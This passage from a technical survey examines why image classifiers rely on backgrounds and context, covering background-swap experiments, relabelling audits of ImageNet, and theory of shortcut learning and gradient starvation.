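### The worst background

Xiao and colleagues also searched for the most damaging background for each object, which is a harder test than a random background. For 87.5 percent of objects, they found a background that made the network predict the background's class. Backgrounds from insect pictures alone could make the network label 67 percent of non-insect objects as insects.

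The 87.5 percent figure is easy to misread, because a search over many backgrounds can succeed even if each one is nearly harmless. If every background misled the network on only 0.2 percent of objects, at random, an object would still have an 86 percent chance of meeting a damaging one in 1,000 tries. The actual backgrounds varied widely in their effect. Most insect backgrounds rarely misled the network, but the worst one did so for 52 percent of the objects that were not insects. That result is better evidence of a weakness than the 87.5 percent figure, because the background was not chosen separately for each object.

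Xiao and colleagues searched for a hard background separately for each picture, against one network. Li (2026), in *A Hard Background Pairing Transfers across Classifiers and Images*, tested whether a hard background stays hard for other networks and other pictures. Li took eight kinds of object and eight kinds of background from COCO. In each pairing, every kind of object has a different background, such as the sea for trucks. Li used twenty ImageNet classifiers to find the hardest of the 40,320 possible pairings, then tested it on other classifiers and on 1,600 new photographs. As a control, Li pasted each object back into its own photograph and excluded classifiers whose accuracy changed by more than one point.

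The remaining 14 classifiers' accuracy fell from 50.3 percent on random pairings to 43.7 percent on the hardest pairing. The difficulty therefore transfers, but a loss of 6.6 points is far from the near-total failure that might be expected from the 87.5 percent figure. All 14 did worse on the hardest pairing, and those with low ImageNet accuracy generally lost most, consistent with the trend in the background gap.

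Much of the loss came from aeroplanes on buildings and trucks on the sea. Without those two objects and two backgrounds, the loss was 3.0 points. Only 2 percent of truck images in COCO contain the sea, but 37 percent of aeroplane images contain a building, so rarity can't explain why buildings are a bad background for aeroplanes. The cause may be the buildings' texture or the other vehicles that usually stand in front of them.

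### Accuracy as the background becomes less related

Xiao and colleagues compared backgrounds from the same class with backgrounds from another class, but mismatches vary in degree. A bird in a kitchen is a greater mismatch than a bird on a background from a picture of a different bird. In *How Far Is Too Far?*, Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026) measured the mismatch on a continuous scale. They made the 1,137 scenes in their collection, ImageNet-OOC1k, by removing the object from ImageNet pictures with inpainting, and checked every result by eye. They then pasted objects from 918 classes onto 260 of the scenes, which gave 953,862 pictures.

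For the scale they used the weights in the last layer of a classifier. Each class $i$ has its own list of weights there, $w_i$, and classes that depend on similar features have similar lists. The distance between two classes is

$$D_{ij} = 1 - \frac{w_i \cdot w_j}{\|w_i\|\,\|w_j\|}$$

which is 0 if the two lists point in the same direction and grows as they diverge. Bersch and colleagues computed it for ten classifiers, put the results on a common scale and averaged them. For each scene they then ranked all classes by their distance from the object they had removed. If that object was a hen, other birds come first. The scale thus compares the new object with the old one, and describes the scene only through the object that used to be in it.

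Six representative models predicted the removed object's class in 13.3 percent of the empty scenes on average, compared with 0.1 percent by chance. This is better evidence about ordinary classifiers than the 3.8 percent for AlexNet, because these models had trained on whole pictures and inpainting leaves no black box. Across all 35 models in the study, about a quarter of the wrong answers were among the 25 classes closest to the removed object, compared with 3 percent by chance. Not every wrong answer is a context-only error, since ImageNet has classes such as "seashore" and "valley" that correctly describe an empty scene.

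When objects were pasted in, accuracy fell in all 35 models as the distance grew. It was 9 to 19 percentage points lower for the 25 most distant classes than for the 25 closest, with a mean drop of 14.5 points. CLIP, a model trained on pictures with captions, followed the same pattern as models trained on class labels.

Bersch and colleagues tested whether the pasting could explain this. The size and position of the objects hardly varied with distance, and controlling for visible seams made almost no difference. Controlling for how hard each cut-out object is to recognise reduced the mean fall to 9.9 points. About a third of the published effect therefore comes from which objects happen to be at greater distances, and the rest comes from the same object being recognised less well in a less related scene.

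Accuracy fell with distance on average, but it rose in 76 of the 260 scenes, strongly in 25. The steepest falls were mostly in natural scenes, while the exceptions were more often places made or used by people. Bersch and colleagues suggest this is because a seabed suits few objects and a living room suits many, but they did not test it. Classifiers may also be more likely to mistake the new object for the removed one when the two are close, because the scene still favours the old class.

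### The objection that the distance is circular

Testing classifiers with a distance derived from classifiers looks circular. If two classes have similar weights, background features that raise the logit of the removed object will tend to raise the logit of the new one too. The formula therefore almost implies that closely related backgrounds will help somewhat, but it doesn't guarantee this, because the same features raise the removed object's own logit even more.

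Bersch and colleagues replied with several comparisons:

- The mean fall was 15.4 points for the eight tested models that had contributed to the distance, and 13.3 for 21 models from unrelated families.
- For seven of the eight contributors, a distance from the model's own weights gave a fall only 0.3 points larger, on average, than distances from other models. The eighth, ResNet-101, had a much steeper fall on its own scale, but so did the other models on that scale.
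- They took three networks trained without labels, kept their features fixed, and trained only a new last layer to tell the ImageNet classes apart. Distances from these layers gave falls of 8.1 to 12.5 points.

This rules out the concern that each model was only tested against itself. A broader objection remains, because every scale that produced the fall came from a layer trained to separate ImageNet's classes. Other kinds of distance gave different patterns. When distance was based on how alike the pictures of two classes look, accuracy first fell and then rose, ending about 2 points above its starting value. Distances from a dictionary-like tree of word meanings gave a similar U shape, and distances from CLIP's text features gave a dip followed by a recovery in most models.

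Bersch and colleagues acknowledge this and argue that a classifier's own geometry is the right one for studying which class it chooses. That is reasonable, but it means that the "semantic distance" in their title is distance as classifiers represent it. The results do not support the general claim that recognition gets worse as scenes become stranger to people, and nobody has compared the scale with human judgements.

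### When the patches find the object and the prediction misses it

In a vision transformer, researchers can look for the point at which the object is lost. Bersch and colleagues looked most closely at ViT-B/16, which divides a picture into 196 patches and computes a list of features for each. The model collects information from all the patches in one further list, which the last layer turns into the logits. Bersch and colleagues applied that layer to each patch's features separately to get a prediction for each patch.

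In 14.1 percent of 75,000 pasted pictures, at least 20 patches predicted the right class but the model as a whole predicted a wrong one. These cases made up about a third of the model's errors. The right class was among the model's top five answers in 98.7 percent of them, but in only 37 percent of the other errors, where few or no patches predicted it.

To test whether the lost answers could be recovered, they replaced the model's first answer with its second when the two scores were close, the patches for the second answer formed a tighter cluster, and the two classes were not near neighbours. The swap corrected 4,705 errors and made 456 correct answers wrong, a net gain of 5.7 points. However, they had chosen the thresholds on the same pictures. With the thresholds unchanged, four other transformers gained only 0.9 to 1.9 points.

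These cases explain little of the fall with distance, because their number changed only modestly as the background became less related. Most of the fall came from pictures in which hardly any patch predicted the object. As with the heat maps, a patch's prediction depends partly on the rest of the picture. The result shows that the right answer is often present inside the model, but not why the final step does not produce it.

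### Small objects and objects in corners

In ImageNet, the object fills about half the picture on average and usually sits in the middle. In *Corner Cases*, Fatima, Jung and Keuper (2025) tested networks on smaller and off-centre objects. They cropped objects along their boxes, shrank them to three sizes, and pasted them in the centre or the top right corner, either on their own inpainted background or on a random one. The table shows the accuracy of ConvNeXt-Base, the best of five networks, which scores 85.9% on ordinary test pictures.

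| Share of the picture | Own background, centre | Own background, corner | Random background, centre | Random background, corner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | 79.8 | 76.5 | 67.4 | 60.9 |
| 9/64 | 74.4 | 70.1 | 50.8 | 46.5 |
| 1/16 | 59.6 | 50.1 | 20.2 | 15.0 |

A random background lowers accuracy on a centred object by 12 points when the object is at its largest and by 39 when it is at its smallest. Moving the object to the corner never lowers accuracy by more than 10 points. *The Robustness Limits of SoTA Vision Models to Natural Variation* (2022) likewise reports that all nine models it tested lost more accuracy when an object changed size than when it changed position.

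The background matters most for small objects, as Torralba's formula predicts, because the prior has more influence when local evidence is weak. But part of the 39 points comes from the experiment's design. Fatima and colleagues had no equivalent of Mixed-Same, and a rectangular crop stands out more on a foreign background than on its original one. Some random backgrounds also contain other objects, and a network that correctly identifies one of those is marked wrong.

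A ResNet-50 with ordinary training recognised about 7 percent of the smallest objects when they were in corners on random backgrounds. After further training on equal numbers of every combination, it recognised 54 percent, so the objects were not simply too small to recognise. Standard augmentation, which crops, blends and partly erases training pictures, raised another ResNet-50's accuracy on ordinary pictures but lowered it for corner objects of all three sizes on random backgrounds.

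### Detectors on new backgrounds

A detector has to propose a box before it can name the object in it, so it can fail earlier than a classifier. *ContextShift* (Zlotnikov, Lazarovich and Ben-Shahar, 2026) moved COCO objects onto photographs of other places and ran five detectors on the results. Missed objects rose by 90 to 227 percent, depending on the detector, while false alarms fell by 33 to 61 percent. The fall in false alarms is weak evidence that new contexts do not make detectors report absent objects, because the researchers had picked backgrounds with no detectable objects in them.

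Most of the loss occurred because the detectors no longer proposed boxes for some objects. In the least compatible fifth of the pairs, the share of objects with any overlapping box fell by 22.5 percent, but where a box remained, its confidence fell by only 3.3 percent. Lowering the confidence threshold therefore recovers only some of the missed objects.

Their measure of compatibility is NPMI, computed from how often an object $o$ and a type of place $p$ share an image:

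$$\text{NPMI}(o,p) = \frac{\log\dfrac{P(o,p)}{P(o)\,P(p)}}{-\log P(o,p)}$$

The compatibility score is 0 if an object and a scene occur together as often as chance predicts, and at most 1. Pizza scores 0.87 with pizzerias and −0.18 with Zen gardens. The detectors did best near the middle of the scale and worse at both ends. Zlotnikov and colleagues found the same on unedited COCO images, where AP was 23 to 35 percent lower in the least compatible fifth than in the middle one, and 6 to 14 percent lower in the most compatible fifth. They suggest that in very typical scenes detectors rely on the object having a particular position, size and lighting. A simpler possible explanation for the unedited images is that the most compatible fifth contains different objects, perhaps smaller or more crowded ones.

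Zlotnikov and colleagues also retrained one detector, YOLO, with about 11,000 edited images added to its training set. It then missed 9 to 21 percent fewer objects on ordinary images, depending on the kind of edit, but produced 22 to 36 percent more boxes in total.

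## Pictures with several objects and one label, 2020 onward

Some of the answers counted as mistakes in the background tests correctly named another object in the picture. The same thing happens with ImageNet's own pictures. In 2020 two groups asked people what these pictures show, to find out how much of the problem comes from the labels.

### How a picture got its label

*From ImageNet to Image Classification* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2020) traces many labelling problems to how ImageNet's organisers combined search queries with checks by crowd workers. The query fixed the label, so a picture found with "desktop computer" could enter the collection only under that label. The workers saw a description of that one class and a grid of pictures, and ticked every picture that contained such an object, whatever else it showed. They did not know what the other 999 classes were.

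A photograph of a desk with a monitor, a keyboard and a mouse could therefore have been labelled with any of those four names, depending on which search found it, and the workers would have been right to approve any of them.

A short calculation by Yun, Oh and colleagues (2021), in *Re-labeling ImageNet*, shows what a network learns from such labels. Suppose that a share $q_k$ of the training pictures that look alike have the label $k$. The average cross-entropy loss on them is

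$$-\sum_k q_k \log p_k$$

which is smallest when $p_k = q_k$. If 60 percent of cluttered desks have the label "desktop computer" and 40 percent have "monitor", the network does best by giving those two probabilities. It can do so by recognising the computer or by recognising a cluttered desk, and the loss is the same.

### What people see in the pictures

Tsipras and colleagues relabelled 10,000 of the validation pictures, ten from each class. For each picture, they combined the top five answers of ten classifiers with the ImageNet label, which gave about 14 candidates. Workers checked each candidate separately. Where a second label seemed plausible, other workers saw the remaining candidates together, chose one for each distinct object, and identified the main object.

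Of the 10,000 pictures, 2,156 contained objects from at least two classes. Classifiers were about 10 percent less accurate on these pictures than on the others, but the difference almost vanished when an answer counted as correct if it named any of the objects present. This shows that the classifiers usually named something in the picture, though they may not have recognised the labelled object. Under this rule, a classifier that overlooks a keyboard on a desk and answers "desk" would also be marked correct.

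In 650 of the 2,156 pictures, most workers chose a main object other than the one on the label. Classifiers still gave the ImageNet label much more often than if they had picked one of the objects at random. In pictures labelled "pickelhaube", a spiked helmet, people tended to name the military uniform as the main object, while the classifiers answered "pickelhaube". Tsipras and colleagues suggest that the classifiers had learned that uniforms often appear in pictures with that label. But the classifiers could instead have recognised the helmet itself and learned that pictures containing one are nearly always labelled "pickelhaube". Separating the two explanations would require pictures of the uniform without the helmet.

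### The guessing oracle

Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues (2020), in *Are we done with ImageNet?*, relabelled ImageNet's whole validation set. They took proposed labels from six classifiers and kept the old label wherever all six agreed with it. People checked the remaining 24,889 pictures, with five raters for each task. The new set has 57,553 labels for 46,837 pictures, and none for the other 3,163.

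"Are we done with ImageNet?" reports that about 29 percent of the relabelled pictures contain several objects, or an object with synonymous labels such as "sunglass" and "sunglasses". This must be a share of the pictures that people checked, because the full set has 57,553 labels for 46,837 pictures. If each picture has at least one label, 10,716 labels are left over, so at most 23 percent of the pictures could have a second one.

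Beyer and colleagues then asked how well a classifier could do if it knew every true label but had no idea which one ImageNet had used. Their "unbiased oracle" picks one of the true labels at random. If $L_i$ is the set of true labels of picture $i$, and $n_k$ pictures have the ImageNet label $k$, its expected accuracy on that class is

$$A_k = \frac{1}{n_k}\sum_{i:\,y_i = k}\frac{1}{|L_i|}$$

More than 75 percent of the pictures with a desktop computer also show a monitor, a keyboard and a desk. If every picture had exactly four true labels, the oracle would be right 25 percent of the time; it is actually right 29.9 percent of the time. The table compares its accuracy with that of three classifiers, in percent.

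| Class | Oracle | VGG-16 | Assemble-ResNet-152 | Noisy Student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Desktop computer | 29.9 | 60.0 | 71.1 | 71.1 |
| Convertible | 73.0 | 78.6 | 95.2 | 97.6 |
| Cucumber | 74.2 | 70.5 | 88.6 | 93.2 |
| Swing | 87.5 | 72.0 | 94.0 | 100.0 |

Beyer and colleagues examined 253 ambiguous classes and found that the better classifiers beat the oracle on most of them. They conclude that part of the progress on ImageNet came from exploiting biases in how the labels were chosen.

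The comparison does show that the pictures contain clues to the search that found them, and that classifiers use these clues. Some of the clues may be harmless. A search for "desktop computer" probably returns pictures with the computer in the middle, and a classifier that named the most prominent object would beat the oracle without relying on the desk at all. The 650 pictures in which people chose another main object suggest that prominence is not the whole explanation. Still, the labelled object is present in every picture used for the oracle, so the comparison cannot show what a classifier would answer if it were missing. (Later researchers searched for photographs of the cue without the object.)

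### Crops that lose the object

A label that is correct for a whole picture can be wrong for the part used in training. The training program usually crops the picture to a random rectangle covering between 8 and 100 percent of its area and keeps the label. In an example from Yun and colleagues, a picture labelled "ox" also shows a barn and a fence. If the crop contains only the barn, the training step raises the "ox" logit for a barn.

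To measure how often random crops miss the labelled object, Yun and colleagues drew 100 crops from each of the 50,000 validation pictures and compared them with the boxes around the labelled objects. Eight percent missed the object entirely. At that rate, an average picture would yield about 24 crops without the object over 300 passes through the training data, the length of their own training runs. Each of these crops trains the network to name an absent object from its surroundings, even if the original picture had a single object and a correct label.

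They also report that only 23.5 percent of crops had an intersection over union above 50 percent with the object's box. This figure overstates the problem, because a crop can score low and still show only the object. For example, a crop that lies wholly inside a large ox and covers a quarter of its box scores only 25 percent.

One remedy used a strong classifier, trained on a much larger collection, to score every class at every position in the training pictures. Each crop then got labels computed from its own region. A ResNet-50 trained this way reached 78.9 percent accuracy, compared with 77.5 percent with the original labels. Allowing several labels but ignoring position gave 78.5 percent, and using position but allowing only one label gave 78.4 percent. The strong classifier's labels brought no gain when each picture had a single label for the whole image, so a better labeller alone did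 not explain the improvement.

The new labels may still depend partly on an object's surroundings. As with heat maps, the score at one position depends on what surrounds it, so the strong classifier could label the barn partly as "ox". A gain of 1.4 points on ordinary pictures doesn't show whether the network still labels pictures "ox" when they contain none.

### From rugby ball to rugby match

When nearly all pictures of a class share a setting, a classifier can learn to recognise the setting instead of the object. Gkartzonika, Gkalelis and Mezaris (2022), in *Learning visual explanations for DCNN-based image classifiers using an attention mechanism*, used heat maps to examine the mistakes of a VGG-16. In pictures labelled "rugby ball", the maps mostly highlighted the pitch and the players, and the classifier failed on pictures of the ball without them. They concluded that it had largely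 learned to recognise a rugby game.

ImageNet's organisers searched for pictures of each class and had workers check the results. A search for rugby balls returns photographs of matches, and a worker who sees a ball in one will approve it. ImageNet has no class for a rugby match or a rugby player, so "rugby ball" is the label that best fits the features of a match. A monitor in a picture of a desktop computer is different, because ImageNet also has pictures labelled "monitor".

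The same VGG-16 was trained on pictures that mostly showed full soup bowls, and it failed on empty ones. It also failed on sunglasses that nobody was wearing. Gkartzonika and colleagues show only a few pictures of each class, so these examples illustrate missing-context errors but do not measure how often they occur.

### Objects that are present and objects that are not

If a picture shows a desk and a monitor but is labelled only "monitor", whether to accept a prediction of "desk" is a question about labelling that a better classifier can't settle. But if a classifier predicts an object that is not in the picture, the prediction is wrong whichever true label is chosen. *When does dough become a bagel?* (Vasudevan, Caine and colleagues, 2022) describes a picture of a mouse, a desk, a monitor and a screen for which the classifier predicted "desktop computer", although there was no computer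 in it.

By this test, the 10 percent loss that Tsipras and colleagues measured on multi-object pictures is mostly a labelling problem, as are answers such as "seashore" for scenes from which Bersch and colleagues had removed the object. Real errors include naming the removed object, which Bersch and colleagues' models also did, and predicting tennis rackets beside people who had none, as Plumb and colleagues' classifier did. Missing a keyboard because there is no monitor in the picture is also a real error, but a single-label test can hide it if "desk" is counted as correct.

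The COCO results show that single labels do not fully explain why classifiers rely on surroundings. The classifiers of Shetty and Singh and their colleagues learned from labels that named both the skis and the person, but still relied on the person to recognise the skis. Naming every object is therefore not enough to prevent this, although labels that also give positions might help.

Networks trained with one label per image can still recognise objects without the things that usually appear alongside them. In *The Impact of the Single-Label Assumption in Image Recognition Benchmarking*, Anzaku, Mousavi and colleagues (2024) placed two to nine randomly chosen cropped objects on a black canvas. For each image, they took the classifier's top predictions, up to the number of true labels, and found that ImageNet classifiers had a considerable ability to name several objects at once.

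Even people cannot distinguish some classes by looking at the object alone. *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (Volkov, Kisel and colleagues, 2026) shows two pictures of white cream on skin. A festival crowd in one suggests that the cream is body paint, and a beach in the other suggests sunscreen, but either cream could be either product. A classifier that answers "sunscreen" because of the beach is relying on the setting, as the annotators did.

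### Audits of the remaining errors

Vasudevan and colleagues reviewed all 676 apparent mistakes that one very large vision transformer made on a 20,000-picture part of the validation set that already had multiple labels. A panel of five found that in 298 of them the answer was correct or unclear, or the label was wrong. They attributed 78.3 percent of the other 378 to confusion between similar things, such as two breeds of dog, and 13.8 percent to spurious correlations.

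That is about 52 pictures, fewer than 3 in 1,000 of those tested. The category also includes answers that resembled nothing in the picture, so the number of context-only errors may be lower. But a classifier has few chances to make such errors on ordinary ImageNet test pictures.

The panel traced some of these errors to the training pictures. For one picture that the classifier wrongly labelled "dishwasher", eight of the ten most similar training pictures showed cluttered dishes with no dishwasher in view.

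The newest full audit, by Volkov and colleagues, covers all 50,000 validation pictures. Seven trained annotators drew boxes around the objects that a viewer notices at once. About 12 percent of the original labels were wrong. The share of pictures with several labels was 33.3 percent, compared with 21.6 percent in Tsipras and colleagues' sample and 14.9 percent in Beyer and colleagues' labels. This share depends on how thoroughly people look for objects. At first, Volkov and colleagues' annotators had boxed everything they could find, including objects a few dozen pixels wide that they could identify only from context.

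Another 3.8 percent of the pictures (1,886) showed no object from any of the 1,000 classes. These could serve as a small test for context-only errors, but Volkov and colleagues leave them out when they compute accuracy. A further 4,150 pictures showed some ImageNet object but not the one on the label. For only about a third of these, their strongest classifier, EVA-02, named an object that was present. Its scores on the old and new labels together imply that it gave the old, wrong label for at least another third, and so was marked correct for naming an absent object. Many of these cases may be mix-ups between similar species, which have nothing to do with context.

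Volkov and colleagues also tested classifiers on the boxes alone. EVA-02's accuracy fell from 91.4 percent on whole pictures to 58.0 percent on tight crops of all 96,051 boxes, which they attribute to the missing scene. But many of the boxes are tiny and show little detail when enlarged. Accuracy on the largest box in each picture was 80.6 percent. Missing context explains only part of this 10.8-point loss too, because a whole picture with several objects has several correct answers, while a crop usually has only one.

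Wrong labels are most common among the pictures that classifiers tend to get wrong. Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, ran 66 ImageNet classifiers and found 1,892 validation pictures that all of them got wrong according to the original labels. Of the 1,833 that could be clearly judged from the new annotations, 61 percent had a wrong label, and another 26 percent had a correct label but showed several labelled objects. In 71 percent, at least one classifier named something that was in the picture. Only 204 pictures had a single, correctly labelled object and no correct answer from any classifier.

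Guo also rescored ImageNet-Hard, a test made of pictures that an earlier model had failed, accepting only objects that the annotators had found. Of the best classifier's answers that had been marked wrong, 26 percent became correct because the object named was present. Of those that had been marked right, 13 percent became wrong because the object was absent. These changes nearly cancelled out, so the classifier's accuracy rose only from 64.3 to 65.3 percent.

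## Why training produces the reliance and why confidence stays high

Incomplete labels can't be the whole cause of the reliance, so researchers have also looked for causes in how training works. They have found several, mostly in artificial problems small enough to solve exactly. Some of these causes also explain how a classifier can be highly confident about an object that isn't there.

### Any cue that predicts the label lowers the loss

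Training lowers the average loss on a collection of pictures, and any feature that helps predict the labels can lower that loss. Geirhos and colleagues call a rule a "shortcut" if it works on the training pictures and on new pictures of the same kind but fails on other kinds. They describe rats that seemed to navigate a maze by subtle differences in colour, until experimenters discovered they were smelling the paint on the walls.

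Torralba's formula shows that when an object is hard to see, the rule with the lowest average error has to use context. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) proves a related result for regression, that there is a trade-off between reliance on a spurious feature and error on new data of the same kind, so some reliance can improve predictions. Neither result explains why a classifier would miss a large, clearly visible cow on a beach.

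### Easy cues can displace better ones

Some features take more computation to extract than others. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, measured a feature's complexity by the number of straight pieces in the boundary it needs to separate two classes. They then joined pairs of small pictures into single images, with a handwritten 0 and a car in one class and a 1 and a truck in the other. Four standard networks classified these images with 100 percent accuracy. Shuffling the vehicles among the test images did not change their accuracy, while shuffling the digits lowered it to chance. Yet one of the four, GoogLeNet, was 95.4 percent accurate when trained on the vehicles alone.

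A network can rely on an easy cue even when a harder one is more reliable. Shah and colleagues tested this with columns of numbers instead of pictures. One simple feature predicted the label 95 percent of the time, and several complex features each predicted it perfectly. Small networks relied entirely on the simple feature and were about 95 percent accurate. The same networks reached 100 percent when the researchers removed that feature.

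*From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) disputes the result on digits and vehicles. It examines the highest-ranked features inside trained networks and finds that the networks generally learn features of the vehicles. Both findings could be right if a network contains information about the vehicle that doesn't affect its answer.

*On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes a cue's predictivity, which is how often it indicates the right label, from its availability, which is how easily a network can extract it. The researchers made images containing a circle and a square, each with a colour that hinted at the label. A ResNet-18 relied too much on the larger shape, even when its colour was the less reliable hint. This may be one reason backgrounds have so much influence, since they often cover more of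 a picture than the object does.

The same pattern appears on Waterbirds, the collection of birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds. The bird itself indicated the label 99 percent of the time. As the background became more predictive in training, accuracy on birds with the wrong background fell much faster than it would for a statistically optimal classifier. Enlarging the bird, or removing patches or colour from the background, raised accuracy again.

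For a very wide network with two layers, Hermann and colleagues derived a condition. Let $a$ be the scale of a cue, their measure of availability, and let $\mu$ be a number that grows with its predictivity. The network is more sensitive to the context than to the object if

$$a_{\text{context}}\;\mu_{\text{context}} > a_{\text{object}}\;\mu_{\text{object}}$$

By this rule, a context cue that is right 84 percent of the time ($\mu = 1$) outweighs an object cue that is right 98 percent of the time ($\mu = 2$) if the context cue's scale is four times as large. The derivation uses several approximations, and the two properties may be harder to separate in practice. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) measured availability differently and found that it rose as the shortcut correlated more closely with the label.

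A bias towards easy cues is not always harmful. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) added a spurious pixel to pictures of digits and compared stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the standard training procedure, with Muon, a newer one that learns different features at more even rates. SGD did better when the pixel was faint and the digit was the dominant cue, while Muon did better when the pixel was bright.

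More data can also change whether a network relies on the background or the object. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, treat learning as finding the shortest description of the labels, counting both the rule and whatever the rule fails to predict. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a background rule takes 100 bits and leaves 0.3 bits per picture to describe, while an object rule takes 1,000 bits and leaves 0.1. The background rule gives the shorter total description up to 4,500 pictures, and the object rule does beyond that. But if the background rule leaves only 0.11 bits per picture, the object rule gives the shorter description only after 90,000 pictures. Marty and colleagues found that networks switched between features in the order this account predicts, on a partly artificial test. The account would also fit the camera-trap results,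 where more pictures from the same ten sites helped little.

### How one cue starves another

Cross-entropy loss can also lead a classifier to rely on surroundings even when the object is easy to see. Once one cue has made the predictions confident, the loss provides little gradient for learning any other. Tachet des Combes, Pezeshki and colleagues (2018) named this gradient starvation in *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks*.

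A model with two cues shows how it works. Suppose every training picture of a keyboard also shows a monitor, and no other picture shows either. Let the object cue have the value $s_o$ and the context cue the value $s_c$ in the keyboard pictures, and the same values with a minus sign in the others. With weights $w_o$ and $w_c$, the probability of the correct class is the same for every picture:

$$p = \sigma(w_o s_o + w_c s_c)$$

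The loss is $-\log p$. Its slope gives the speed at which gradient descent changes each weight:

$$\frac{dw_o}{dt} = (1-p)\,s_o, \qquad \frac{dw_c}{dt} = (1-p)\,s_c$$

Both speeds contain the factor $1-p$, which shrinks as the predictions improve, whichever cue improved them. If both weights start at zero, they stay in the ratio $s_o : s_c$. The cues' contributions to the logit, $w_o s_o$ and $w_c s_c$, therefore stay in the ratio $s_o^2 : s_c^2$.

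If the monitor is three times as strong a cue as the keys, so that $s_o = 1$ and $s_c = 3$, it contributes nine times as much to the logit. When the logit reaches 5, 4.5 of it comes from the monitor and 0.5 from the keys. The classifier then gives the correct class a probability of 0.993, and the factor $1-p$ has fallen from 0.5 to 0.007, so learning has almost stopped. At this point, the keys alone give "keyboard" a probability of 0.62, while the monitor alone gives it 0.99. Without monitors in the training pictures, the whole logit of 5 would have had to come from the keys.

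In *Gradient Starvation*, Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues (2020) say that one feature starves another if making the first stronger causes the fully trained network to respond less to the second. They prove that this happens in a simplified model of very wide networks when two features of unequal strength are linked in the training examples. Geirhos and colleagues mention a similar effect in animals. An animal that has learned that a flash of light predicts food sometimes fails to learn a second signal that predicts the food equally well.

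Pezeshki and colleagues also tested the idea by training classifiers to tell low digits from high ones in coloured images. The colour matched the label in 80 to 90 percent of training images but only 10 percent of test images. Test accuracy was 23.7 percent with ordinary training and 68.4 percent with a penalty on large logits, which keeps $1-p$ from vanishing. This is weaker evidence for starvation than it appears. A quarter of the labels were deliberately wrong, so a classifier that used only the digit could be right at most 75 percent of the time. Colour was therefore the better cue in training, and relying on it would have lowered the average training error even without starvation. The researchers also used the test images to choose the settings for all the methods.

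More recent theory covers complex object cues. In *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026), the true label depends on whether two signals agree, so neither signal predicts it alone, while a spurious cue predicts it directly but imperfectly. In a two-layer network, the spurious cue competes with the true signal and eventually suppresses it. By contrast, *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) describes networks that first learned the colour of digits and later relied mainly on the digits themselves. Noise in the data and in training influenced the balance between the two.

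In the keyboard example, a few pictures of keyboards without monitors would make a difference. The classifier gives each of them a probability of only 0.62 for the label "keyboard", so each affects the weights more than fifty times as much as an ordinary picture does. Even so, these exceptions may not correct the classifier quickly.

### Why a perfectly predictive object is not enough

Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, asked why classifiers rely on the background even in very easy tasks where some training pictures have an unusual one. In these tasks, the object always determines the label, a straight boundary can separate the classes using the object alone, and the background matches the label only most of the time. Their simplest case has four kinds of picture, such as cows on grass, cows on sand, camels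 on grass and camels on sand. The object cue is +1 or −1, the background cue is $+B$ or $-B$, and a share $q$ of the pictures have the usual background.

At the start of training, all pictures have the same influence. The first step changes the object weight in proportion to 1 and the background weight in proportion to $(2q-1)B$, where $q$ is the share of pictures whose background matches and $B$ is the strength of the background cue. If the background matches in 95 percent of pictures, its weight changes in proportion to $0.9B$. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) found that the behaviour of a linear model of this form on pictures whose background does not match changed where $(2q-1)B$ passed the strength of the object cue. Above that point, the first step also gives the background a larger weight than the object.

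With unlimited training, the background weight in the four-picture case would become negligible compared with the object weight. But the gradients shrink as the loss falls, so this happens slowly. Nagarajan and colleagues proved that the background's contribution, relative to the object's, declines only in proportion to $1/\ln t$, where $t$ is the training time. Going from a thousand steps to a million halves it. To check this in neural networks, they took equal numbers of usual and unusual pictures and copied the usual ones until they outnumbered the others ten to one. Networks trained on the enlarged set relied more on the spurious cue, even though the copies added no new examples.

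A second problem remains even after unlimited training. Many boundaries can separate the training pictures perfectly, but gradient descent with cross-entropy moves a linear classifier towards one of them, the max-margin classifier. This classifier has the smallest weights that give every picture a margin of at least 1. A picture's margin is its logit if the label is positive, and minus its logit if the label is negative.

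Nagarajan and colleagues observed that separating more pictures by their objects takes larger weights, perhaps because larger collections contain more difficult examples. Let $W_{\text{all}}$ be the size of the weights needed to separate all the pictures by their objects, and $W_{\text{exc}}$ the size needed for the exceptions alone. There are few exceptions, so $W_{\text{exc}}$ is much smaller. It is therefore cheaper to use the background for the usual pictures and the objects for the exceptions. If $r = W_{\text{exc}}/W_{\text{all}}$ and the background cue is +1 or −1, its weight $w_b$ satisfies

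$$1 - 2\sqrt{r} \;\le\; w_b \;\le\; \frac{1}{r} - 1$$

For $r = 0.04$, the background weight is at least 0.6. Moving an object to the other background then lowers its margin by at least 1.2, so a picture whose margin was 1 is misclassified. As the exceptions become as common as the usual pictures, $r$ approaches 1 and the background weight approaches zero. The bounds apply to linear classifiers. For deep networks, Nagarajan and colleagues offer the argument as intuition and support it with experiments. In one, coloured lines added to photographs made a ResNet fail.

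*Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy* (Puli, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) demonstrates the effect with a linear model trained on 1,000 examples. Each example had one number that always equalled the label, a shortcut number ten times as large that matched the label 90 percent of the time, and 298 numbers that were noise. The model fitted every training example, with a loss of about a billionth. On data where the shortcut matched the label only 10 percent of the time, its accuracy was below 40 percent.

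The noise made this possible. The model used the shortcut for the 900 or so ordinary examples and fitted each exception using its particular noise, which required smaller weights overall than relying on the perfect cue. A new exception has different noise, so the model gets it wrong. Puli and colleagues proved that this can happen even when a model has fewer weights than training examples. Hermann and colleagues, by contrast, found linear models relatively unbiased. They used three times as many examples and a third as many dimensions, which probably made it harder for their models to fit exceptions by noise.

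A classifier that uses only the perfect cue gives every picture the same margin, while one that also uses the shortcut gives ordinary pictures larger margins than exceptions. Puli and colleagues therefore proposed losses that stop rewarding a margin once it is large enough, and proved that, in their linear example, a classifier with equal margins must ignore the shortcut.

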